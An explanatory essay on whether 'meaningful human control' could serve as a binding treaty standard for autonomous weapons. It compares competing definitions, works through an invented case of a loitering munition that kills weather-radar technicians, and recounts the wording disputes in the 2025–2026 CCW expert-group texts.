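# Could "meaningful human control" work as a treaty standard? A comparison with effective control and command responsibility

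## What is "meaningful human control", and why is it proposed for a treaty?

Meaningful human control is a proposed legal requirement that people keep substantive, not nominal, control over weapons and the force those weapons apply. No treaty defines it. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined the phrase in 2013 when discussing autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, now wants binding rules that preserve such control. Governments discuss the matter mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers.

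The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. In November 2026 they told their Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons, and left open whether it would be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty, although the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

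A binding instrument, such as a treaty or a new CCW protocol, creates obligations for every state that consents to it, and a state that breaks them violates international law. A non-binding instrument, such as a declaration or a set of guiding principles, records what governments intend or expect. It may well shape military manuals and procurement, but a government does not break the law merely by ignoring it. Vague wording is therefore a bigger problem in a treaty than in a declaration, because somebody eventually has to decide whether a particular state complied with the treaty.

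### Weapons that find their own targets

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those tasks. UN documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The weapon "selects" a target only in the sense that it strikes whatever produces the sensor readings people chose beforehand. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, and it excludes many advanced weapons. For example, the British government told Parliament in 2012 that its armed Reaper drones were not autonomous, because the crew had to command every weapon release.

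Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, is a defensive example. In its automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires, since a crew might have only seconds to react. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, in effect a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. It searches for the emissions of air-defence radars and dives into their source. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), listed Harpy among the few deployed weapons that move about and attack without a person approving the specific target.

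UNIDIR also asked why systems like Phalanx had caused so little alarm. Much of the reason is where armed forces use them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that armed forces currently use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often under human supervision. It also warns of loosening constraints on where armed forces may use such weapons and against what targets.

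Sensor-fused munitions, the main example in Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), illustrate the risk to civilians. They search an area for a set signature, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and home in on the first object that matches. That object could be a tractor or a school bus, since their engines are hot too. The commander positions the search area shortly before launch and after that has no say over what the munition hits within it. People control such a weapon only in advance, by choosing the signature, the size of the area and how long the weapon runs. Anyone who wants a legal standard of human control has to decide whether that is enough.

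### What the law already asks of an attacker

International law has separate rules on whether a state may use force (*jus ad bellum*) and how it must fight once it does (*jus in bello*). The United Nations Charter governs the first and permits force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the second. The two apply independently, so a country resisting an invasion must follow the same targeting rules as the invader. Meaningful human control is a proposal about how to fight, so a state that starts an unlawful war would still violate the Charter even if its officers personally approved every shot.

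Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the three IHL duties that govern targeting. Most lawyers regard these duties as binding even on states that never joined the protocol.

Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

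All of this depends on circumstances that change, sometimes within minutes. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and an unlawful one once it returns to civilian use, even though its shape and engine heat stay the same. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because no formula fixes how much civilian harm is too much. In its 2023 report, which the ICRC quoted in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the expert group accepted that states need control over autonomous weapons to comply with these duties.

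One objection to a new treaty is that the law already presupposes human judgement. The British government said in 2013 that existing IHL was sufficient, and Russia said the same in November 2026. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) gives the most careful reply, starting from the point that IHL addresses people. A commander has to anticipate the results of the process a machine runs, because the machine does not itself apply legal rules. The commander makes a legal judgement about each "attack", but an attack may comprise several strikes on several objects, and the law sets no exact limit on its extent or duration. As weapons become able to operate over wider areas for longer, governments may be tempted to count a long sweep across a whole district as one attack, which a commander need judge only once, at the start. Every rule would then appear satisfied even though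 nobody had considered the particular people and objects at risk. An explicit duty to keep meaningful control over each individual attack is meant to keep attacks small enough for a person to assess.

This argument does not depend on how well machines recognise targets, so better sensors do not refute it. But it rests on a prediction about how governments will read the word "attack", and a government that shares the worry could still prefer to clarify what the word means. The ICRC wants a treaty partly for other reasons. In its 2026 working paper, it asks for prohibitions that IHL does not now contain, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, so that the new text "does not merely restate" existing law.

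### Three legal questions about control

Lawyers already use the word "control" for several purposes, and "meaningful human control" is easy to misread unless the reader separates them. Suppose a state gives loitering munitions to an armed group abroad, and a crew from the group launches one that destroys a bus full of civilians.

The strike raises three separate legal questions. The first is whether the supplying state is responsible for it. A state is not normally responsible for what a private group does, but international law treats the group's conduct as the state's own (lawyers call this attribution) if the state had enough control over it. The second is whether the crew's commander is criminally liable as an individual. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, control means a superior's material ability to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. The third is whether the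 crew used the weapon lawfully. This depends on rules of conduct, the duties that people owe when they attack, and the question arises even if the munition hits nothing. A court could consistently find that the crew broke the law, that the commander was not criminally liable and that the supplying state was not responsible.

Meaningful human control is a rule of conduct, so the proposed treaty would require control and treat its absence as a breach. In cases about attribution or command responsibility, judges look for control after something has gone wrong, and finding it helps make somebody liable. A defendant in such a case will therefore say there was very little control, whereas under the treaty the same officer would have every reason to say there was plenty.

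In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argue that without a control requirement, nobody may be punishable for a machine's unlawful strike. The machine cannot be guilty of a crime, and a commander who could neither foresee nor prevent what it did would usually escape liability. With the requirement, they say, prosecutors could charge a commander simply for using a weapon without control, whether or not it caused unlawful harm. But a treaty duty on states does not by itself create a crime, so someone would still have to write the offence into criminal law.

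In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), Masoud Zamani, an international lawyer at the University of British Columbia, warns against carrying tests from one setting to another. As a comparison, he says lawyers would misapply the tests for attributing private conduct to a state if they used them to decide whether an individual had aided and abetted a crime. A test that describes a structure, such as the relation between a government and a militia, may be of little use to someone making a decision on the battlefield.

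### Where the phrase came from

On 26 March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's doctrine, published two years earlier, was less categorical. It described an unmanned aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor. According to the doctrine, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal provided that the system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law.

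Article 36, an organisation named after the article of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to review new weapons, compared the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April. It welcomed the minister's pledge, which it read as ruling out fully autonomous weapons, but thought that the doctrine called the pledge into question and that the government needed to explain what "human control" meant. Some human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, even when the weapon is fully autonomous, and Article 36 did not regard that alone as sufficient control. It therefore asked the government to commit to *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, and outlined what that would involve: adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive act by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. What else the phrase might require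 has been disputed ever since. A Commons debate that June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), showed the difficulty. A minister repeated the pledge but added that some defensive systems could already run in automatic mode, though always with a person involved in setting the parameters.

The organisation Article 36 took the phrase to CCW delegates in November 2013. It gave the example of someone who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else. That person is part of the weapon's operation but hardly in control of it. When the CCW held its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, Article 36 called for a new legal instrument with a positive obligation of meaningful human control. UNIDIR recorded that many states welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it. Human Rights Watch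 and IHRC counted at least nine states that raised human control at the 2014 meeting and at least 27 a year later. Those figures show how fast the subject spread, but they include states that preferred "appropriate" or "effective" to "meaningful", and some that had only expressed interest.

The phrase also became less specific about what humans must control. Article 36 had written of control over individual attacks, but by 2014 UNIDIR found that people were leaving out that qualification, so the phrase could mean control over the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. Zamani finds an ambiguity even in the original paper, where meaningful human control is in one place a duty that applies to all attacks and in another the criterion for which weapons to ban.

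Article 36, which coined the phrase, explained in 2016 that the word "meaningful" serves mainly to indicate that the necessary form of control "requires further definition". It thought critics who called the word vague had missed the point, because "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spelled out what they required. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) called the phrase a "placeholder".

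"Meaningful human control" is useful in diplomacy because governments can endorse the phrase without agreeing on what control means. Some think it means a person approving each target, and others think careful design and testing can provide it. This vagueness is also the main objection to putting the phrase in a treaty. The United States, in a submission that Zamani quotes, told the UN that concentrating on control would "obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties, and Zamani concludes that the phrase has yet to produce a clear and enforceable standard. Even Human Rights Watch and IHRC, who want it in law, conceded that states would first have to agree on a shared definition.

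UNIDIR was less concerned about the lack of a definition, because treaties on the conduct of war already contain undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering", and states have managed with them. That is a fair answer to the view that a treaty must define every term, but it does not show that the word "meaningful" could decide a case. After the bus has burned, the government whose forces launched the munition will say that its officers chose the signature, the area and the hour, and that this was meaningful human control. A binding standard would need to provide a legal basis for rejecting that claim.

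## What would the phrase require of the people using a weapon?

A government that chose a weapon's target signature, search area and running time had some control over it. Whether that was meaningful human control depends on the definition, and the leading definitions disagree most about weapons that people launch and then leave alone.

An invented example illustrates the disagreement. A commander sends a loitering munition to search an area of 20 by 20 kilometres for two hours and destroy any air-defence radars it finds. The munition has passed its tests. It dives at any transmitter whose signal matches a stored profile, and nobody can contact it after launch. Six hours before launch, the commander's staff checked the area for civilian transmitters and found none. Three hours before launch, the national weather service parked a mobile radar there to follow a storm. Some weather radars use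 the same frequency bands as military ones, and this one's signal matches the profile. The munition destroys it and kills two technicians.

Since meaningful human control is a rule of conduct, the strike itself doesn't settle whether the commander had enough of it.

### What the commander has to know

One list of requirements comes from Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, name four elements of control:

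- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the surroundings;
- timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Timely action includes starting the weapon while the information about its surroundings is still relevant. The commander in the example knew what to destroy and how the munition worked, but the information about the area was six hours old and wrong. Under this definition, the launch was probably a breach.

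The munition's clean test record is not enough, because Roff and Moyes treat predictability as depending on where people use a weapon as well as on how they built it. They note that a commander can foresee less as the area grows, the search lengthens and the surroundings become more complex. If the same munition searched an area two kilometres by two for ten minutes, it would cover a hundredth of the ground, and a commander could vouch for it far more easily. Roff and Moyes also want a person to make a legal judgement about every attack at the tactical level, where officers direct individual engagements. A general's order to destroy the region's air defences would not count. This requirement adds little for one munition with one warhead, but it would matter a great deal if the commander released forty of them to search the area for a week.

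Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) sorts similar requirements into three components. The decision-making component covers what the operator understands and the time available to deliberate. The technological component covers features of the weapon, such as reliability and a means of intervening after activation. The operational component limits targets, area, duration and the delay between a person's legal assessment and the use of force. An operator should understand, among other things, what the system might identify as a target. In the example, this is the requirement that would have made a difference, because a commander who knew that weather radars could match the profile would have told the staff to look for them, and to look again just before launch.

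In a 2023 study, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that states and experts seem to agree that users need some knowledge of this kind. SIPRI adds that users must be able to reasonably foresee and limit what the system does. But none of these lists specifies how recent the information must be, or how large an area one person can be said to understand. Roff and Moyes admit that specifying a sufficient level "may be difficult in detailed terms".

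### Whether anyone has to be able to stop it

Now suppose the weather service had arrived with its radar ten minutes after the launch. No check before the launch would have revealed the radar, and only someone able to call off the munition could have saved the technicians.

The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report in which the Secretary-General summarised governments' submissions, contains a list that bears directly on this. It is often described as six abilities, though strictly it is sufficient information plus five abilities. People should be able to:

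- exercise their judgement to the extent IHL requires;
- limit the types of tasks and targets;
- limit the duration, area and scale of use;
- redefine or modify the system's objective or mission;
- interrupt or deactivate the system.

The commander could set limits before launch but could not change or interrupt the mission afterwards. If a treaty made every item compulsory, the launch would breach it however good the intelligence was, and so would launching the same munition over an empty desert. Zamani similarly objects in the Lieber Institute article that munitions do not return once activated, and that the list mixes legal duties with technical specifications as though every kind of system could satisfy both. Zamani also finds it unclear whether judgement "to the extent required" by IHL refers only to existing law. If it does, that item adds nothing to a commander's existing duties.

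But the Secretary-General was compiling views, not drafting a treaty, so it may be unfair to read the list as requiring every item. Human Rights Watch says explicitly that no component is enough by itself and that each one promotes control, but it doesn't say how many can be missing. A prosecutor could point to the missing radio link, and the defence to the two-hour limit and the restriction to radars. The three components are a useful guide for negotiators, but they don't settle whether the example meets the standard.

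Roff and Moyes want some means of timely intervention, but they accept that another system or process might supply it and say that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. An onboard check that aborted the dive whenever a signal resembled a weather radar might therefore satisfy them even with no person watching. If a human supervises, a working paper that the United Nations (2019) circulated to the expert group lists that person's needs as awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so. An operator who sees the words "match found" for three seconds has the mechanism but lacks the awareness and the time.

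### Who has to choose the target

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, think any single formula will be too loose for some weapons and too strict for others. For example, they consider the Dutch government's approach too loose because planning an attack would count as enough control, even if the weapon then searched for hours. A rule against all autonomy would be too strict because it would prohibit defensive systems such as Phalanx.

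In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini instead propose a strict default with agreed exceptions. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The right-hand column applies these levels to the radar mission.

| Level | Division of labour | In the radar mission |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The commander picks one known radar and fires at it |
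| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Software lists five transmitters and the commander picks one |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | The munition finds a transmitter and circles until someone approves |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks while a person can abort | The munition dives unless a supervisor stops it |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | The commander launches the munition and waits |

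In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) propose that every weapon should have to operate at L1 or L2 unless states agree internationally on an exception. They would allow L3 where people had already chosen the targets during planning, since the operator then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They would also allow L3 against people where no civilians are present, since someone could still check whether a soldier was trying to surrender. L4 might be enough for purely defensive systems that shoot at objects.

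The radar mission is at L5 and fails outright. It would fail even if the intelligence were perfect and the munition hit exactly what the commander wanted. Loitering also counts against it, because the situation that justified a launch can change during the search. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the Harpy NG, a newer version of the radar-hunting Harpy that can search for up to nine hours. In that time an enemy could move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital.

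They do make an exception for weapons whose area and running time are so narrow that the user really chooses the target. The exception covers a salvo of missiles fired at one particular line of tanks, even if each missile picks its own tank. The British Brimstone missile, which can search an area that its operator designates, is a borderline case that they would not exempt. The Royal Air Force had Brimstone modified so that people could select targets with a laser, because the earlier, purely autonomous version was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. That shows a stricter rule can be workable, although rules of engagement reflect policy as well as law.

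This definition is the clearest, and a court could apply it without deciding how much information is enough. It is also the hardest to persuade states to accept, because a state that already owns radar-hunting munitions would have to give up using them autonomously until other states agreed to an exception.

### Whether the outcome traces back to a person

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. Their *tracking* condition requires the behaviour of the whole system, including the weapon, its crew and their procedures, to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Zamani's Lieber Institute article quotes the idea as behaviour that must "covary with moral reasons of a human agent". Their *tracing* condition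 requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for the result. Neither condition requires anyone to approve a target or hold an abort button.

The commander wanted to spare civilian transmitters, but the form of a signal determined where the munition flew, regardless of whether soldiers or forecasters were sending it. The staff also had no procedure that would have halted the launch when the weather service arrived. The tracking condition therefore fails, though the tracing condition is probably met, since the commander understood the munition and was prepared to answer for it.

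When an officer approves every strike on a screen with no idea how the software picks its targets, a human makes each decision, but perhaps nobody has the understanding that tracing requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini also see this danger, and would add duties to train operators and to design weapons whose suggestions people can understand. Tracking and tracing would be difficult to use as treaty language because a court would have to work out whose moral reasons counted. Drafters could substitute the legal reasons that already bind an attacker, but that would bring the condition close to the ICRC's approach.

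### Control over the weapon or over its effects

In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, the ICRC said that IHL requires control over a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but not necessarily direct human control over the weapon itself at every stage. As the ICRC also says, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. Control over effects therefore has to come largely from the limits people set in advance, and from measures such as barriers that keep civilians out.

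The question about the radar mission then becomes whether the commander could reasonably foresee and limit what the munition would hit in that area during those two hours. On the original facts the answer is probably no, because the intelligence was old and the civilian and military signals overlapped. If the weather radar arrived after launch, much depends on how likely that was. A mobile weather unit is foreseeable in open countryside in storm season but would be very surprising in a closed military zone in the desert.

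The verdicts differ most on that desert mission. With no civilians for a hundred kilometres, the commander may have very good control over the munition's effects but none over the munition itself. The launch could be lawful under the ICRC's reading of existing law. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid it without an agreed exception, and it would fail the Secretary-General's list if every item were compulsory. If the munition were instead flying over a city and a supervisor had an abort button, the supervisor would have more control over the weapon than the desert commander, but might have far less over its effects, with thousands of civilians and transmitters below.

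The ICRC's treaty proposals go further than its reading of existing law. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the proposals include human supervision and the power to intervene. A treaty clause that covered only effects would be weaker than what the ICRC is asking for.

*Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, takes a sceptical view. According to the post, launching an autonomous weapon is still a human decision, although it may be a broader and "more policy-like" one that leaves individual targets to software. An attacker's ordinary duties apply to that decision as they do to any other. On this view the commander plainly had control, and the question is whether the staff took feasible precautions. A sceptic could also say that the effects approach only renames existing duties, because a duty to foresee and limit effects looks much like the duties of distinction and precautions.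 But that resemblance has a practical advantage, since military lawyers already ask what an attacker could reasonably have foreseen.

### Is there a right amount of control?

Zamani's Lieber Institute article quotes the United States telling the UN that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The United States also told the UN that computers may perform some functions better than people. Phalanx is the obvious example, because it may have only seconds to fire.

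This is a good objection to a treaty that prescribes one level of control, but few of the definitions prescribe one. Amoroso and Tamburrini built their scheme on the same premise, that no single level suits every case. The ICRC ties control to the circumstances of a specific attack, and several governments told the Secretary-General that the nature of control would depend on the system and its use. A requirement can vary with circumstances and still be a duty, as a driver's duty of care does when the weather changes.

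Who sets the level remains in dispute. Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to set it together and in writing, while the American approach leaves it largely to the armed forces that use the weapon. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy confined unsupervised targeting mostly to non-lethal force against equipment, but as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, it also authorised senior officials to override the policy. A state may well use such a power responsibly, but other states have little reason to rely on a limit that it can waive for itself.

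### Could human control make things worse?

Most of these definitions assume that human involvement makes unlawful harm less likely. In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020), Shin-Shin Hua, a lawyer affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, disputes this for future weapons that keep learning while in use. Hua argues that such a weapon could analyse far more intelligence than an officer could and might find better options that people overlook. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing only against itself, discovered unconventional moves. A supervisor might distrust an equally unconventional choice of target, override it and cause more civilian deaths. Hua calls this "reverse automation bias", the opposite of the better-known tendency to trust a machine despite signs that it is wrong.

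In Hua's illustration, a weapon plans to strike target X, which would cause ten civilian casualties, and the supervisor switches to target Y because it looks more lawful. The printed text says Y causes *fewer* than ten casualties, but the argument needs Y to cause more, since otherwise the override would be a success. If Y does cause more, Hua says, the duty to take constant care to spare civilians would require insulating the weapon from its supervisor. Hua would replace the requirement of human approval with a test from another lawyer, Alan Schuller, which asks whether people can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with IHL. Hua adds a duty to program the weapon for the best compliance feasible.

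Hua accepts that whether a supervisor helps or hurts is an empirical question, but Go is weak evidence about it. Go players can see the whole board and the rules determine who won, whereas an armed force may never learn whom it killed. The illustration also depends on a supervisor who can redirect the attack, since one who could only cancel it could not send the weapon to Y. Hua's point is therefore a stronger argument against letting supervisors redefine a mission than against letting them interrupt one, although cancelling a strike can also lead to deaths if the target goes on to kill people.

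Amoroso and Tamburrini reply instead that a weapon might outperform soldiers on average and still make mistakes that any soldier would catch, because machines and people err in different ways. They mention image-recognition systems that researchers fooled into classifying school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. Those systems are old now, but the argument requires only that machines' errors, however frequent, differ enough from people's for a person to catch some of them in the time available.

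Hua and the ICRC are both concerned with the predictability of learning weapons, but they reach opposite conclusions. Hua thinks people could predict that a weapon will obey the law without being able to predict or explain its individual choices. The ICRC (2026) says that when machine learning changes how a weapon functions after activation, and the user cannot understand, predict or explain the output, the resulting lack of control may make the weapon indiscriminate by nature. Hua would have the better argument if extensive testing could establish lawful behaviour in every setting where an armed force might use the weapon. This is difficult when a weapon keeps changing, because the weapon in use differs slightly from the version that was tested.

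Some lawyers would want human control even over a weapon that complied perfectly with IHL. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow IHL better than soldiers do, but they argue that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets and never requires them, so a person can always decline. They cite George Orwell's account of choosing not to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. An autonomous weapon that attacked every lawful target would remove that choice, and war might become deadlier even if violations of the law did not increase.

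Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh this consideration, and that it would lose force if engineers could build restraint into the machine. The argument is also chiefly about killing people, so it gives much less reason to keep a human decision before a weapon fires on an unmanned radar than before it fires on soldiers. In the weather-radar case, the technicians died because of a mistake, and more accurate recognition might have saved them as well as a merciful operator could.

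### Would another adjective help?

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Arthur Holland Michel (2026), a writer on military technology, partly blames the word "meaningful" for the long deadlock. Holland Michel calls the word vague and too passive, since an armed force could satisfy it with a checklist and "a kill-switch that you'll never touch". The article proposes "mindful" human control, meaning that the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and aware of how fatigue or bias might affect the decision. A weapon's interface could help, for instance by making the user confirm from another source that no civilians are near a target before approving an attack. Holland Michel also mentions a similar proposal, "meaningful human deliberation", by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute.

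Human Rights Watch defends the existing phrase. Borrowing from Article 36, it says "meaningful" is more general than "appropriate", which depends on context, and less tied to outcomes than "effective" or "sufficient". It prefers "control" to "judgment" or "intervention" because control includes both reasoning and the action that carries it out. The expert group's September 2026 report instead uses "control and human judgement", with no adjective for control.

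"Mindful" covers a case that the other definitions can miss, in which the operator has every technical means of control but pays no attention. But it describes a state of mind, which is hard to prove, and attention without the means to act on it is not control. The commander could have paid full attention for two hours and still been unable to call the munition back. Holland Michel allows that it may be too late to change the phrase, and suggests that investigators could instead use mindfulness as a yardstick, asking whether the user was attentive and whether the user trusted the machine uncritically. For the radar mission, they would look at the hours before launch and ask whether anyone on the staff had thought about weather radars.

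## What have states agreed about human control so far?

On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus a report that treats "control and human judgement" as necessary for using autonomous weapons lawfully. The report is not legally binding, and it puts no adjective before "control". Governments had worked on it for three years, with thirty days of formal meetings, and in the last week they were still arguing about whether "control" or "judgement" should come first. The order affects whether the control has to be human.

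### The rolling text of 2024 and 2025

In 2023, the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Diplomats could therefore draft treaty-like clauses without committing anyone to a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, used a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as governments commented on it. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

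The United States opposed this phrase, even though "context-appropriate" seems to allow for its point that no single level of control suits every weapon. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks, the United States argued that IHL contains no such requirement, that states interpret "human control" and related terms differently, and that combining judgement and control "in a single package" leaves even more room for interpretation. It wanted the group to set out in detail what IHL already requires and specific measures for implementing it.

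By 18 December 2025 the group had a version on which it had provisionally found consensus, with the usual proviso that nothing was final until everything was. The third part of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (the name is the official abbreviation for the expert group) has the control clause at paragraph 6. It states that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Under paragraph 7, states "should" ensure it through measures that include:

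- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
- effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself;
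- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

The invented radar mission, in which a munition kills two weather technicians, is a fair test of this list. If the munition destroys itself after finding nothing within its two hours, it would satisfy the measure on deactivation, because self-destruction is allowed under the text as an alternative to a person switching the weapon off. The munition can strike only once, inside a fixed area, at one type of target. Those limits seem reasonable, but the list sets no maximum for any of them, so a time limit of a week would also count.

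The commander might have breached the duty to ensure that the effects can be "adequately anticipated". The staff's information was six hours old, and a lawyer could well argue that this was inadequate. But "adequately", like "meaningful", still requires somebody to decide how much is enough. A separate rule prohibits using a weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL", which leaves the question to existing law.

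### Why the order of the words mattered

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, records that the chair's draft of the final report went out on 7 July 2026. Paragraph 36 dealt with human judgement and control, paragraph 37 with the context and paragraph 38 with the measures. Under the draft, human judgement and control did not necessarily mean constant, direct human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to adopt the text as it stood or in a stronger form, and named paragraph 36 among the elements to keep.

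At the final session, which opened on 31 August, the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, records the arguments that followed.

The word "human" naturally covers both nouns in "human judgement and control", but only judgement in "control and human judgement". Under the second wording, the control could come from something other than a person, such as a software limit or a procurement rule.

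Israel supported the change. It argued that the older phrase presented judgement and control as one concept, which encouraged people to read it as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. Israel accepted that other readings were possible. In its view, people can exercise their judgement by designing the system, setting its operating limits, planning the mission and deciding whether to activate the system, without supervising every stage.

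The United Kingdom also supported the new order, on the grounds that armed forces control their weapons in many ways over a weapon's lifetime and that controls operated by humans are only one part of this. In its view, humans must still make the judgements that the law requires, for instance about an attack's expected effects, and measures of control put those judgements into practice. A minister had told Parliament in 2013 that weapons would always be under human control, and the British position in 2026 was more exact about which part of that control a person has to supply.

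Pakistan thought it was dangerous to reverse the order and put control before judgement. It argued that control is always human, as judgement is, because people set the area, duration and target profile and keep the power to deactivate the weapon. If the text attached "human" only to judgement, Pakistan said, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. It also thought judgement should come first because people have to decide what the law requires before they can impose controls to achieve it. Japan agreed that judgement comes before control but still supported the reversal.

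Several governments disliked the new word order but were prepared to accept it. Greece preferred the original but could accept the change because the next sentence said that human beings exercise the control. Canada would agree if the rest of the paragraph kept the human role in deciding how much control was necessary. Norway called even "human judgement and control" a major concession, and its consent to the reversal depended on the surrounding paragraphs.

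These conditions suggest that the order of the nouns mattered less than the sentence after them. A text that says human beings exercise control gives Pakistan little reason for its fear. But people often quote a phrase without the sentence that explains it, as they did when they dropped "over individual attacks" from Article 36's original formula.

### Whether control has to last after launch

The next sentence of the chair's proposal said that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that the use will comply with IHL. Much of the debate was about that condition.

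Pakistan explained the problem most carefully. If the condition is making the determination, a government satisfies the paragraph by making it. Officers could conclude in good faith before the launch that everything would be lawful, and the condition would be met even if they had no means of constraining the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, meaning how people behave, from capacity, meaning what they are able to do, and a careful commander may still lack the capacity to constrain the weapon.

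Norway objected that the sentence implied that a determination made before activation is always enough. It said that this is sometimes the case, but that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, which can mean reassessing an attack as circumstances change.

Ireland had proposed different wording, which Norway supported and extended. Under the combined version, as Norway read it out, constant direct control is not necessary, and people may exercise control at different stages of the system's life. But however they do so, they must make the judgements needed to determine that the use is lawful in its circumstances. They must also remain able to give effect to those judgements while the system operates, including when changed circumstances call for reassessment.

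Singapore objected to the duty to keep that capacity throughout the operation. It thought that the words implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy, and that armed forces could not fulfil the duty. It gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to think and intervene meaningfully.

Norway replied that the wording did not mean this. If the law requires a judgement at some point, a person has to be able to apply the result to the system at that point. If the law requires no new judgement during an interception, nobody needs the power to stop it.

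Singapore's example works against a duty to be able to interrupt every shot. It works less well against a duty covering the whole period of operation, because an air-defence system may be switched on for days but fire for only a few seconds. A crew that cannot stop one interception can still switch the system off when an airliner is due. The phrase "throughout the operation" doesn't distinguish between the two duties, and a drafter who wanted Singapore's agreement could have made the distinction explicit.

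The radar mission is a harder case. Suppose again that the weather service's technicians arrive ten minutes after the launch. The commander probably complied with the chair's proviso, having concluded beforehand that the attack would be lawful. Norway would presumably say that two hours is long enough for circumstances to change, and that the Irish and Norwegian wording therefore required the commander to have some way of acting on the change. The commander could answer that nobody knew the technicians were there, so no occasion for a new judgement arose. Accepting that answer would reward an armed force for not looking for changes. To exclude it, the wording would need to require a way to learn about changes as well as a way to respond to them.

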